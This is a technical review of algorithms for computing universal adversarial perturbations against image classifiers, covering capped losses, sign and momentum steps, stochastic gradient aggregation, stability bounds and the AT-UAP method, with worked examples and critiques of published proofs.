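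Now suppose that C's loss is ten times as steep, 10(v₂ − v₁ − 0.5). The gradient of the sum becomes (−8, 11), so the steps lower v₁ and raise v₂ until v reaches (−0.8, 0.8), which fools only C. The steps have correctly maximized the total loss, which is 8.6 there and −4.2 at (0.8, 0.8). The problem is the objective, which is higher at the worse perturbation because C's large loss outweighs the other two.

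Cross-entropy can produce the same effect because −log p grows without bound as p approaches zero. Its gradient with respect to the correct label's score has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.001 for an image that the network classifies correctly with p = 0.999 and 0.999 for one that is already misclassified with p = 0.001. The images that v has already fooled therefore dominate the direction of the step, and those furthest from being fooled contribute almost nothing.

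Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image:

ℓ̂(x + v) = min( ℓ(x + v), β )

Once an image's loss reaches β, its gradient is zero and it stops affecting the steps, unless later steps bring its loss below β again. With β = 9, this happens when the probability the network gives the correct label falls to e⁻⁹, about 1 in 8,100. In a network with 1,000 labels, the most likely label always has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, so every image at the cap is misclassified. The predicted label of most images changes well before that point, and these images continue to affect the steps while their loss is below β.

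The three-image example can use a stricter cap that holds each loss constant once its image flips. C's loss is still ten times as steep, and the steps have size 0.1.

| Steps | Images that still count | Direction of the step | v afterwards | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A, B, C | (−, +) | (−0.3, 0.3) | C |
| 4 to 8 | A, B | (+, +) | (0.2, 0.8) | B, C |
| 9 | A | (+, 0) | (0.3, 0.8) | B, C |
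| 10 | A | (+, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) | B |
| 11 | A, C | (−, +) | (0.3, 0.8) | B, C |

C dominates the first three steps and then stops contributing, so A and B move v the other way. The ascent reaches (0.3, 0.8), which fools two images instead of one, but then leaves that point because A still pushes v₁ upward. Steps 10 and 11 then repeat forever, so the result depends on when the run ends. Shrinking the step size would make the swings smaller, and saving the best perturbation so far would remove this dependence.

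The cap does not always help. If C's loss has its original steepness, the uncapped ascent fools two images, while the capped one moves to (0.5, 0.5), where B flips and stops contributing to the gradient. The contributions of A and C to the gradient in v₁ then cancel, v₂ rises to its limit, and the ascent stops at (0.5, 0.8), where it fools only B. A cap of 9 on cross-entropy should reduce this problem, since images keep contributing to the gradient for some time after they flip.

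Shafahi and colleagues tested the cap on Inception-V3, an ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of 78%. For each value of β, they computed perturbations with sign steps on five random subsets of the training images and measured accuracy on the whole validation set. Perturbations computed with β = 9 lowered accuracy more than those computed without a cap. The test covers only one network and one update rule, but others later adopted β = 9, including Liu and colleagues in their SPGD baseline.

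Another remedy is to give more weight to the images on which v does not yet fool the model. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses no real photographs and gives more weight in its average to the samples that the perturbation affects least.

### Plain, momentum and normalized steps

Any gradient method can replace the sign step. Shafahi and colleagues compared four on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, using a wide residual network with a clean test accuracy of 95.2%. They generated each perturbation from 5,000 images, with batches of 128, a budget of 8 and a step size of 1. Lower accuracy under attack means a stronger attack.

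| Update rule | Change to v at each step | Test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | α g | 42.56% |
| Momentum | α m, where m is a decaying sum of past gradients | 13.08% |
| Adam | α times a running average of g, divided by the root of a running average of g² | 13.30% |
| Sign steps | α sign(g) | 13.79% |

Adam and sign steps both normalize the gradient, so the size of the step barely depends on the size of g. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that Adam behaves like sign steps with momentum. Shafahi and colleagues found that the normalized methods converged faster than plain gradient steps and were less sensitive to the step size. The perturbations from the normalized methods had clear geometric and checkerboard patterns, while the one from plain gradient steps looked like noise.

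The gradient of cross-entropy is small when the network is confident in the correct class, which helps to explain this. A network with 95% test accuracy is usually very confident about its own training images, so 1 − p is close to zero for most of them when v is small. Plain gradient steps therefore barely move v at the start. A sign step ignores the gradient's size and moves each pixel by a full unit, so a pixel can reach the limit of 8 in eight steps.

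Momentum gave the lowest accuracy of the four by a small margin, even though it involves no normalization. With a typical decay factor of 0.9, gradients that agree from step to step add up to as much as ten times a single gradient, so momentum also lengthens the steps in v. This suggests that plain gradient steps failed mainly because they were too short. A larger step size might have closed much of the gap, but finding a good one takes trial runs, which are mostly unnecessary with normalized steps.

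Momentum can also be combined with sign steps by taking the sign of m instead of g. Liu and colleagues found that this raised SPGD's fooling rate on the source network by 1 to 4 percentage points across five ImageNet networks. For perturbations computed on AlexNet and VGG-16 together, Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on dynamic maximin optimization, report that momentum raised SPGD's average fooling rate over six networks from 37.2% to 54.3%. Liu and colleagues report a rise from only 74.1% to 74.4% for the same source and test networks. The fooling rates without momentum are so far apart that the gain from momentum probably depends on settings that differ between the two experiments.

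### Losses built on the network's scores

Several later methods replace cross-entropy with a loss computed directly from the logits, the scores that the network converts to probabilities. In the formulas that follow, fᵢ is the logit of label i for the perturbed image x + v, and c is the image's original label. These losses are minimized, so the signs in the update are reversed.

The logit loss is the simplest and depends on only one label's score. A targeted attack with target label t minimizes −f_t, and an untargeted attack can minimize f_c. Cross-entropy equals −f_c + log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ), so its gradient involves every label's score. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, attribute the lower fooling rates they obtained with cross-entropy to this difference. Because the logit loss has a constant gradient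 with respect to its score, images that the model classifies confidently contribute fully from the start, but images that v already fools also keep contributing. Like cross-entropy, the logit loss is unbounded.

The same paper introduced DF-UAP, short for dominant-feature universal perturbation, which limits the logit loss. Its untargeted version minimizes

max( f_c − maxᵢ≠c fᵢ , −κ )

The first term is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. Optimizing the loss reduces this difference until another label leads by κ, after which the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. Thus κ plays the role of β, and setting κ = 0 would give the strict cap from the three-image example. Unlike capped cross-entropy, this loss keeps its full gradient on images that the network classifies with confidence.

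For a chosen label t, the loss is max( maxᵢ≠t fᵢ − f_t , −κ ). Zhang and colleagues tried a version in which the rival's score, maxᵢ≠t fᵢ, is used only to apply the cap and does not contribute to the gradient. They wanted the perturbation to contain strong features of the target class, and thought that pushing other scores down might interfere with that. With "sea lion" as the target, this change raised the ordinary fooling rate on all five networks, by 0.3 to 4.5 points, but the share of images classified as sea lions fell on three of them. The largest drop was on AlexNet, from 57.6% to 49.4%. The untargeted version keeps both scores in the gradient so that the optimization can settle on a dominant label by itself.

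Cos-UAP, from Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, compares whole score vectors. If f(x) is the vector of all scores for the clean image, the method minimizes

cos( f(x), f(x + v) ) = f(x)·f(x + v) / ( ‖f(x)‖₂ ‖f(x + v)‖₂ )

This is the cosine of the angle between the clean and perturbed score vectors, and the loss rewards turning the score vector away from its clean direction. The loss needs no labels, and since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, no single image can dominate the average. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes neither the cosine nor the predicted label. Adding the same number to all scores changes the cosine but not the label, so the loss matches the fooling rate imperfectly.

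The gradient of the cosine with respect to the perturbed scores has length sin θ / ‖f(x + v)‖₂, where θ is the angle between f(x) and f(x + v). It is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction or in opposite directions. The published algorithm starts at v = 0, where the vectors are identical, so the gradient there is zero. The method works anyway, presumably because rounding errors leave a tiny gradient that a normalizing optimizer magnifies into a full step.

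The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the first score down at three stages of an attack on a network with three labels. The network's scores for a clean image are (8, 2, 0), so the original label is the first. The value κ = 10 is only for illustration.

| Loss | Clean image: (8, 2, 0) | Just fooled: (4, 5, 0) | Far past the boundary: (0, 16, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.003 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
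| Cross-entropy, β = 9 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Logit loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DF-UAP, κ = 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With sign steps, only the relative strengths within a row matter, because taking the sign removes any common factor. Uncapped cross-entropy gives the most weight to the image that needs it least. DF-UAP weights the images equally until they are well past the decision boundary.

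In practice the choice of loss matters less than these differences suggest. Liu and colleagues ran SPGD with a logit loss and with capped cross-entropy on five ImageNet networks. Fooling rates on the source network differed by less than 2 points, and neither loss was ahead on all five. Cos-UAP's fooling rates on the same networks were 0.1 to 3.1 points higher than DF-UAP's. The 2021 paper also tried the apparently similar goal of making f(x + v) resemble f(v), the scores for the perturbation alone. This did about as well as Cos-UAP on AlexNet and GoogLeNet but worse on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The gap was largest on ResNet-152, at 80.2% against 90.2% for Cos-UAP.

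### Search without gradients and search under constraints

All these methods need the gradients of the source network. Evolutionary search needs only its outputs. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, maintain a population of up to 50 candidate perturbations and score each one by

misclassification rate − λ max( 0, ‖v‖ − ε )

The penalty replaces projection, so a candidate may exceed the norm limit ε, but its score drops in proportion to the excess. In each generation, the algorithm favours high-scoring candidates, mixes pairs of them pixel by pixel and randomly resets a small fraction of the pixel values. Over the run, ε decreases from 85 to 35. The algorithm switches to a new batch of 64 images every four generations so that the candidates don't specialize to one batch.

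After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, the perturbation lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. An earlier evolutionary method had reached 44.6% after 1,408 rounds, with a mean squared pixel change of 394, compared with less than 50 for the new method. The search reduced the perturbation's size much more than it increased its effect. Between the first generation and the last, the norm fell from about 110 to 40, while the misclassification rate on the current batch rose from 51.6% to 54.7%, or two more images out of 64.

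Gradient steps are much stronger than evolutionary search. Shafahi and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the same architecture, which they call Inception-V1, from 69.7% to 19.8% within a budget of 10. Their budget allows a mean squared change of up to 100, so the comparison somewhat favours them. The evolutionary search also takes a lot of compute. Scoring 50 candidates on 64 images for 64 generations takes about 205,000 forward passes, roughly as many as SPGD needs for 20 passes over 10,000 images, though SPGD adds a backward pass to each. Wang and colleagues call their approach computationally intensive for large sets of high-resolution images. It is mainly useful against a network that an attacker can query but not inspect.

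Other work changes what counts as an acceptable perturbation. A norm limit suits photographs, but a loan application or a sensor reading has to obey rules, such as a fixed relation between several entries. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, look for the smallest v such that every generating example changes its class and still satisfies a set of constraints g(x + v) ≤ b. Their method, CAPX, gives each condition on each example its own multiplier λ and penalty weight ρ. If h is the amount by which a condition fails, the condition adds

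λζ + (ρ/2)ζ², with ζ = max( h, −λ/ρ )

to the function that v has to minimize. After each gradient step on v, CAPX increases λ by ρζ, so a condition that still fails weighs more in the next step. At intervals it also raises ρ for the failing conditions. This has the opposite effect to a dominating image in uncapped cross-entropy, because weight builds up on the examples that v has not yet fooled. CAPX also returns the best perturbation it encountered instead of the last one.

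Nishad and colleagues tested CAPX on five collections of loan, network-traffic and industrial sensor data, counting an attack as successful only if the example changed class and met the constraints. On traffic data for intrusion detection, CAPX succeeded on 58.3% of unseen examples in 7 seconds. The DeepFool-based algorithm succeeded on 4.4% in 388 seconds, and ConAML, a variant that handles linear constraints, succeeded on 10.3% in 415 seconds. The DeepFool-based algorithm ignores the constraints, so its low success rate is little evidence of how often it changes labels. On the loan data, even CAPX succeeded on only 2.9%.

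CAPX processes all examples in parallel, so it gains speed in the same way as SPGD. But it stores a multiplier and a weight for every example and condition, requires differentiable constraints, and computes each perturbation for examples of a single class. Nishad and colleagues did not test it on images, so its results can't be compared with ImageNet fooling rates.

A closed-form method can skip most of the iteration. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) compares one such method with projected gradient ascent on the average loss, for networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions. The method computes one smoothed gradient per sample and derives a common direction from the matrix of their second moments. This avoids repeatedly averaging gradients over many samples, which the paper describes as computationally demanding. However,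 the method uses only the gradients at the unperturbed inputs, whereas gradient ascent recomputes them as the perturbation grows.

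## Gradient noise: sign cancellation, batch size and added noise

SPGD estimates the gradient of the average loss from a batch of images, so each estimate depends on which images the batch contains. The sign step then turns every entry of that estimate into a full step up or down, however small the entry is. Liu and colleagues describe a resulting dilemma in choosing the batch size. With small batches, the gradients vary so much between steps that many steps cancel. With very large batches, the gradients are stable, but the perturbation may overfit the images used to compute it and do worse on new ones.

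### How sign steps cancel

Liu and colleagues illustrate the cancellation with four coordinates of two successive gradients:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Total of two sign steps | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Sign of that sum | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

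In the first and fourth coordinates, the sign of −0.01 in one gradient cancels the sign of 1.00 or 0.70 in the other, so v does not change there. Adding the gradients before taking the sign would have moved all four coordinates up. Liu and colleagues call this effect "gradient vanishing", a term that usually refers to gradients shrinking as they pass back through many layers of a neural network.

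Momentum with a decay factor of 0.9 recovers one of the two lost coordinates. The first step is still (−1, 1, 1, 1). The second step takes the sign of 0.9 times the first gradient plus the second gradient. This sum is about (0.99, 0.11, 0.35, 0.62), so all four coordinates increase and the total is (0, 2, 2, 2). The first coordinate's two steps still cancel because the algorithm used the first gradient's −0.01 before it computed the second gradient's 1.00.

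Giving large gradients more weight isn't always an advantage, since with cross-entropy the largest ones may come from images that v already fools.

Cancellation matters more because of the budget. Suppose the gradient at one pixel follows a normal distribution across images, with a mean 0.05 standard deviations above zero, so the pixel should go to +10. A step based on a single image moves it up with a probability of only 52%. Over a pass of 10,000 images, upward steps would outnumber downward ones by about 400, give or take 100, so counting them would almost always give the right direction. But projection keeps the pixel between −10 and 10 by discarding any movement past those limits, so the pixel's value reflects only the last few hundred steps.

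The next table gives the pixel's long-run average value under these assumptions, with steps of one unit. The last column shows the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two different batches (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones), assuming that every pixel has the same ratio of average to standard deviation.

| Batch size | Chance that a step goes the right way | Average value of the pixel (limit 10) | Cosine between two batch gradients |
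|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 2.8 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 56% | 6.6 | 0.02 |
| 250 | 79% | 9.6 | 0.38 |

With single images, the pixel uses just over a quarter of its budget on average. The exact figures depend on the assumed 0.05, and a real gradient varies as v changes.

Liu and colleagues measured the same pattern in SPGD. With larger batches, successive gradients pointed in more similar directions, and the algorithm took fewer sign steps. The fooling rate, averaged over five networks, rose with the batch size, then fell when the batches became very large.

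### Why very large batches may do worse

Reduced cancellation explains the rise. Liu and colleagues explain the fall by citing research on network training, which has found that large batches tend to end in sharp optima. For a universal perturbation, a sharp optimum is a v at which the average loss on the generating images is high but drops quickly if v changes a little. The average loss on new images peaks in slightly different places, so a perturbation on a narrow peak can lose much of its effect on them, while one on a broad plateau keeps it. The noise in small-batch gradients can move v off a narrow peak, whereas the more precise gradients from large batches keep it there.

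The analogy with training is loose. Training adjusts millions of weights that can take any value, whereas v has 150,528 coordinates for a typical ImageNet network, and many of them end up at the limit of the budget. The gradient at those coordinates points outward, so v isn't at an ordinary peak, where the gradient would be zero.

A simpler explanation for the fall is that larger batches take fewer steps. Small batches take more sign steps in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that they kept the number of passes fixed. In 20 passes over 10,000 images, a batch of 250 gives 800 steps, a batch of 2,500 gives 80, and a batch of all the images gives 20. A coordinate needs ten steps to get from zero to its limit, so a run of 20 steps leaves almost no chance to correct one that starts in the wrong direction. The title of one training paper that Liu and colleagues cite, *Train longer,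 generalize better*, suggests taking more steps as the remedy.

### Stochastic gradient aggregation

Liu and colleagues designed stochastic gradient aggregation, or SGA, to keep the noise of small batches while taking fewer signs. It separates a search, which uses small batches and whose position the algorithm throws away, from the actual update of v. One outer iteration works as follows:

1. Draw an outer batch of 250 images. Copy v to a temporary perturbation u, and set a running sum G to zero.
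2. Draw a small inner batch at random from the outer batch and compute its average gradient g at u.
3. Add g to G. Then move the copy: u ← P(u + α sign(g)), where P is the projection to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been M inner steps.
5. Discard u and update the real perturbation once: v ← P(v + α sign(G)).

The four-coordinate example shows the difference between u and v. If v starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the two inner steps use the two gradients in the table, the copy u moves to (−1, 1, 1, 1) and then to (0, 2, 2, 0), which is where SPGD would have ended. G is (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), so SGA returns v = (1, 1, 1, 1).

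The inner search also uses only the signs of the gradients, and its steps cancel in the same way. This does less harm because u only determines where the algorithm computes the next gradient, and the running sum keeps the gradients at full precision.

The settings differ between source networks. A traversal here means enough inner steps to use each image of the outer batch once on average. The last two columns give the total work for a full run of 20 passes over 10,000 images.

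| Method and source network | Inner batch | Traversals | Inner steps per update of v | Gradients of single images | Successive backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD, all networks | none | none | none | 200,000 | 800 |
| SGA, AlexNet | 1 | 2 | 500 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| SGA, GoogLeNet | 2 | 2 | 250 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| SGA, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 800,000 | 80,000 |

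Both methods update v 800 times. SGA needs two to four times as many gradients and must compute them in sequence, because each inner step starts from the u that the previous one produced. A graphics card processes 250 images far more efficiently together than one by one, so the small inner batches for AlexNet and GoogLeNet take a long time for their size. Liu and colleagues report that SGA takes about three times as long as SPGD on VGG-16. They consider the extra time negligible because the attacker computes the perturbation only once.

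### Where SGA's advantage comes from

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more stable gradient and fewer sign operations. That explains why SGA should beat SPGD with batches of 10, but not why it should beat SPGD with batches of 250, which also takes the sign 800 times and averages its gradients over as many images. If u stayed fixed during the four traversals, each would produce the same gradients, and the sign of G would be the sign that SPGD uses. The random draws make G slightly noisier than SPGD's gradient. If the inner batches are independent draws, some images appear more often than others, and the sum is about as noisy as an average over 200 images.

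SGA's advantage over SPGD with batches of 250 must therefore come from the points that u visits. For example, suppose v has one coordinate and the average loss has a slope of +0.2 at v = 2, −0.1 at v = 3 and +0.3 from v = 4 upward, so there is a narrow peak between 2 and 3. SPGD with exact gradients and steps of 1 alternates between 2 and 3 forever. In SGA, noise from the small first inner batch at v = 3 may produce a gradient of +0.1, which takes u to 4. If the next three inner steps compute gradients of +0.3 at 4, 5 and 6, then G, the sum of the four gradients, is 1.0 and v moves to 4.

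This also suggests one reason why searching for too long could hurt. With one-unit steps, u can cross the whole budget from −10 to 10 in 20 steps, and 100 steps can take it far from v. Gradients computed there may have little to do with the loss near v.

Liu and colleagues tested three parts of the design. They computed the perturbations on VGG-16 and averaged the fooling rates over all five networks. They then repeated the tests on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

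The most informative test changes step 5 so that the algorithm keeps the final u as the new v instead of summing the gradients. This makes it SPGD with small batches and the same number of gradient computations as SGA. The variant had clearly lower fooling rates than SGA on all four source networks, so the extra gradients alone don't explain SGA's gain.

The second test compared inner batch sizes of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and a batch of 10 gave the best result on VGG-16. Plain SPGD was the baseline, since SGA reduces to it without an inner search. The third test varied the number of traversals, and the fooling rate peaked at four.

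The last two tests show that SGA needs some tuning, and the best inner batch size ranged from 1 to 10 images across source networks. The average over five networks includes four that an attacker couldn't use for tuning without access to them.

A comparison with larger SPGD batches would have been useful. With batches of 1,000 and 80 passes, SPGD takes 800 steps and computes 800,000 gradients, as many as SGA computes on VGG-16, and it could compute each batch in parallel. The first test matches SGA's computation only for SPGD with small batches, the version most prone to cancellation.

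### Evidence for the sharp-optimum explanation

The tests show that summing gradients along a search path works, but they don't measure sharpness. Liu and colleagues take the link between large batches and sharp optima from network training, without measuring how quickly the loss falls around their own perturbations. They also don't compare the loss on generating images with the loss on new ones at different batch sizes. Their batch-size comparison averages over five networks, so it can't distinguish overfitting to the generating images from overfitting to the source network.

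The results with few images give some indirect support. A perturbation should fit its generating images more closely when there are fewer of them, and SGA's lead over SPGD on the source network grew from 2.5 percentage points with 10,000 images to 15.6 with 500. But if the batch size and the number of passes stayed the same, 500 images give only 40 updates of v. SPGD may have fallen behind because it took too few steps, while each SGA update used up to 500 inner steps.

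Better measurements exist for attacks on single images, though they address a related question. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compares attacks that stabilize the gradient. It measures how much the loss varies around the final adversarial image and how steep it is there. The less the loss varied, the better the image fooled other networks. The rank correlation between variation and success was −0.92 with ResNet-50 as the source network and −1, an exact reversal of rank, with Inception-v3. For steepness, the correlations were −0.90 and −0.87, respectively.

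These correlations are strong, but they rest on only nine attacks and concern transfer to other networks, not to other images. They also can't show that flatness causes the success, since stabilizing the gradient could improve both flatness and success. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) also found in experiments that flat maxima help single-image attacks, but notes that there is still no theoretical analysis of why.

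A direct test for universal perturbations would compute them with several batch sizes but the same number of steps, add small random vectors to each, and record how much the loss drops on the images used to compute the perturbation and on new images. After the perturbations are computed, the rest of the test needs only forward passes through the network.

### A bound on the gap between generating and unseen images

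A mathematical treatment of the same gap comes from Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*. They study

τ = | E[ average loss on the generating images − expected loss on a new image ] |

where E averages over the choice of generating images and the randomness of the algorithm. They call τ the transferability gap. When the attacker computes v on the target network itself, τ concerns only new images, not transfer to another network.

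Jin and colleagues also consider an attacker who uses a substitute network with the same architecture as the target but different weights. They state that the gap is then at least as large as the first gap, and exceeds it by at most a constant times the distance between the two networks' weights. The upper limit follows from the assumption that the loss changes gradually with the weights, but the lower limit can fail. Suppose the average loss on the substitute is 4.0 for the generating images and 3.5 for new ones, a gap of 0.5. If the target is easier to fool and has a loss of 4.0 on new images, the gap between the substitute and the target is zero.

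To bound τ, Jin and colleagues use algorithm stability, which measures how much the result depends on any single generating image. Rerunning the algorithm with image i replaced by a fresh one gives v⁽ⁱ⁾. Image i played no part in computing v⁽ⁱ⁾, so the loss of v⁽ⁱ⁾ on image i is a loss on an unseen image. Averaged over all images and all random draws, the difference between the losses of v and v⁽ⁱ⁾ on image i equals the gap. If the loss changes by at most L when the image moves by one unit of distance, the gap is at most L times the average distance between v and v⁽ⁱ⁾. They measure this distance after trimming both vectors so that image i keeps valid pixel values.

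A small gap between the fooling rates on generating and unseen images doesn't imply a strong attack, since an algorithm that always returns v = 0 has a gap of zero and never fools the network. The gap is also already small in the standard test, where the 2016 algorithm's two rates differed by at most 2.4 points. A useful theory would have to cover small image sets, where the two rates diverge.

### Clipping to the pixel range

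Jin and colleagues also argue that existing algorithms confine v to a very small region. Because a perturbed pixel has to stay between 0 and 255, a pixel of value 4 can fall by only 4 under a budget of 10, and a pixel of value 251 can rise by only 4. They assume that the algorithm clips the stored perturbation after every step to the range that the current image allows.

If such a run converges, adding its limit to any generating image must keep the pixels in range, because v is trimmed to fit each image again on every pass. At the pixel in the example, the two images allow only values from −4 to 4. If one image is black at a pixel and another is white, v must be 0 there. Among 10,000 photographs, nearly every position is probably black in some and white in others, so v would converge to almost zero.

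The theorem holds for algorithms that work this way, but the published pseudocode doesn't. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues (in the algorithm they posted in 2018), and Liu and colleagues (in SGA) project v only onto the norm budget. That budget is the same for every image, so the theorem implies only that v stays within it. Their fooling rates are consistent with this, since a perturbation close to zero couldn't change the labels of 93.3% of images on CaffeNet. The theorem also requires the run to converge, which sign steps of a fixed size don't guarantee.

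Trimming often happens at a different point. An implementation can trim the perturbed image x + v to the valid range before passing it to the network, which affects the loss for that image but leaves the stored v unchanged. Jin and colleagues themselves state the optimization problem this way, with v ranging over the whole budget and only the copy added to each image being trimmed. Their assumption would hold for code that trims an adversarial image to the valid range and then subtracts the clean image to get the new v. Such code processes images one at a time, whereas SPGD applies a single update for a whole batch.

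### Fixed limits for each pixel

As a replacement, Jin and colleagues propose a fixed range for each pixel, equal to the average of the ranges that individual images allow. Suppose the budget is 10 and a pixel is black in 20% of images and has a middling value in the rest. The images where it is black allow changes from 0 to 10, and the others allow −10 to 10. The average range is then −8 to 10, whereas trimming the perturbation to fit every image would leave 0 to 10. The attacker has to estimate these averages from the generating images, so the method assumes a large set of them.

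The fixed range is much wider than the intersection of all the ranges but narrower than the plain norm budget that the published algorithms use. If those algorithms used the fixed range instead, clipping the final image might remove less of v.

Jin and colleagues prove a bound on this loss for a single pixel. If v lies within the fixed range, the probability that trimming removes at least t units from the pixel is at most exp(−2t²/ξ²), where ξ is the budget. The proof is sound because the lower limit of the allowed range always lies between −ξ and 0, and there is a known limit on the probability that such a bounded quantity is far from its average. But the bound is weak. For a budget of 10, it is 61% for a loss of 5 units or more and 14% for a loss of all 10 units, the most that trimming can remove.

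They then state the same bound for the whole vector, but it fails there. In the example with 20% black images, if v is −8 at the pixel, trimming removes all 8 units whenever the pixel is black, which has a probability of 20%. The single-pixel bound for t = 8 is exp(−1.28), or about 28%, so it holds. If two such pixels are black independently of each other, the probability that at least one loses 8 units is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, which exceeds 28%. With 150,528 independent coordinates, the probability is practically 1. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent, but a single black pixel where v is −8 is enough for a loss of 8 units.

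The usual way to extend a bound from one coordinate to many is to multiply it by the number of coordinates. For t = 10 that gives 150,528 × 0.135, or about 20,000, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

A weaker guarantee still holds. Averaged over images, trimming removes at most a quarter of the budget from any one pixel, or 2.5 units out of 10, as long as v stays within the fixed range. In the example it removes 20% of 8, or 1.6 units. This bound would be enough to argue that trimming does little harm on average, but it doesn't support the high-probability statement that Jin and colleagues use in the rest of their proof.

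### Adding Gaussian noise

The algorithm they propose, SUAP (stochastic universal adversarial perturbation), combines the fixed range with random noise:

v ← P( v + α ∇ℓ(x + v) + √(2α/b) w )

Here w is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise, b is a constant that sets the amount of noise (a smaller b means more noise), and P cuts v back to the fixed range. The update uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, so the cancellation that Liu and colleagues describe doesn't arise. It also lacks the normalization that made sign steps less sensitive to step size in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments.

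Adding scaled noise to gradient steps comes from Langevin methods, where it can reduce the gap between training and test performance. Adding identical noise to two runs can't bring them closer, because the noise cancels in their difference. Jin and colleagues nonetheless give the intuition that two runs on nearly identical image sets stay close because they receive identical noise. Their proof instead gives the second run a mirror image of the first run's noise along the line that joins the two perturbations. Mirrored Gaussian noise has the same distribution as the original, but it makes the distance between the runs fluctuate at random. The proof tracks a function h of this distance that rises more and more slowly as the distance grows. Random fluctuations lower the average of h, because a decrease in distance changes h more than an equal increase. Under suitable conditions, this average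 then shrinks exponentially.

The final bound on the stability S after k steps has the form

S ≤ L ( 2 min{ R(k), D } + e^(−aαk) D/c ) + 2t

D is the largest distance between two perturbations within the budget, which is 2ξ√d for d coordinates. For a budget of 10 on a typical ImageNet input, D is about 7,760. R(k) comes from the difference between the algorithm and the continuous-time version used in the proof, and it grows like √k. The constants a and c depend on the settings, and t is the trimming allowance from the previous bound. Jin and colleagues describe the bound as falling exponentially at first and then rising slowly to a fixed constant.

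That fixed constant is weaker than the trivial bound LD. Two perturbations within the budget are at most D apart, so S can't exceed LD for any algorithm. After many steps, the exponential term vanishes and R(k) exceeds D, which leaves a bound of 2LD + 2t, more than twice LD. If the loss is capped at 9, the gap also can't exceed 9.

The bound isn't any tighter earlier in the run. At the start, the exponential term alone is at least LD, because h never exceeds the distance itself and c is therefore at most 1. The bound can drop below LD only if this term shrinks before R(k) has grown much. But 2R(k) reaches D by the time αk equals bD²/(16d). The conditions on h limit how fast the exponential term can fall in that time:

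- h starts at 0 with a slope of 1, and its second derivative has to stay above −1/D for distances up to D. This makes h(D) larger than D/2.
- The equation that defines h makes its second derivative at most −(ab/4)h. At distance D this is below −abD/8.
- Both can be true only if a is smaller than 8/(bD²).

When 2R(k) reaches D, the exponent aαk is therefore less than 1/(2d), or about 3 in a million for an ImageNet input. The exponential term has barely decreased by then, and the growth of R(k) also outweighs the decrease at every earlier step.

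The same equation restricts the noise by forcing b below 4/(lD²), where l is the assumed limit on how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. The standard deviation of the noise at each step is then larger than D√(αl/2). The perturbation's budget is 10 units per pixel, so αl has to be less than about 3 in a million to keep the noise in a single update from exceeding it. Most image classifiers have kinks in their loss, so the limit l doesn't exist for them.

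SUAP may still work well as an attack even though its bound is loose, but the published paper contains no fooling rates. Jin and colleagues place their experiments in an appendix and state that the measured gap follows their analysis. A gap below the bound would be weak evidence for that analysis, since every perturbation within the budget satisfies the simpler limit LD. A gap that fell early in the run and then rose would support the shape they predict, and a comparison with SPGD under the same fixed range would show whether the noise helps.

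## Optimizing against altered images and altered network weights

SGA, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes each update of v depend less on the particular images in one small batch. Another family of methods makes the network harder to fool before each update. The algorithm alters the images, and in later work also the network's weights, to raise the network's confidence in the correct labels, and then computes the gradient for v under these altered conditions. A perturbation computed from a few thousand images and one set of weights may exploit peculiarities of both, such as images that happen to lie close to a decision boundary. A perturbation that still works after these alterations should depend less on such peculiarities.

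### AT-UAP: making the images harder to fool

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, state the idea as a max-min problem:

max over v of E[ min over x* of L( f(x* + v), y ) ], with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ and ‖x* − x‖₂ ≤ r

Here f gives the network's scores, y is the correct label of image x, and x* is an altered copy of x within distance r of it. L is the logit loss −f_y, which rises as the score of the correct label falls. The inner minimization moves each image to where the network gives the correct label its highest score, and the outer maximization raises the loss on the moved images.

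One iteration of their method, AT-UAP, has four steps:

1. Draw 32 images. For each one, start with x* = x and g = 0.
2. Repeat ten times: g ← g + ∇ₓL(f(x*), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(x*), y)‖₂, then x* ← x* − (r/10) g/‖g‖₂, with pixel values cut off at 0 and 255.
3. Take one step with the optimizer Adam that raises L(f(x* + v), y), averaged over the batch.
4. Cut off each coordinate of v at −ξ and ξ.

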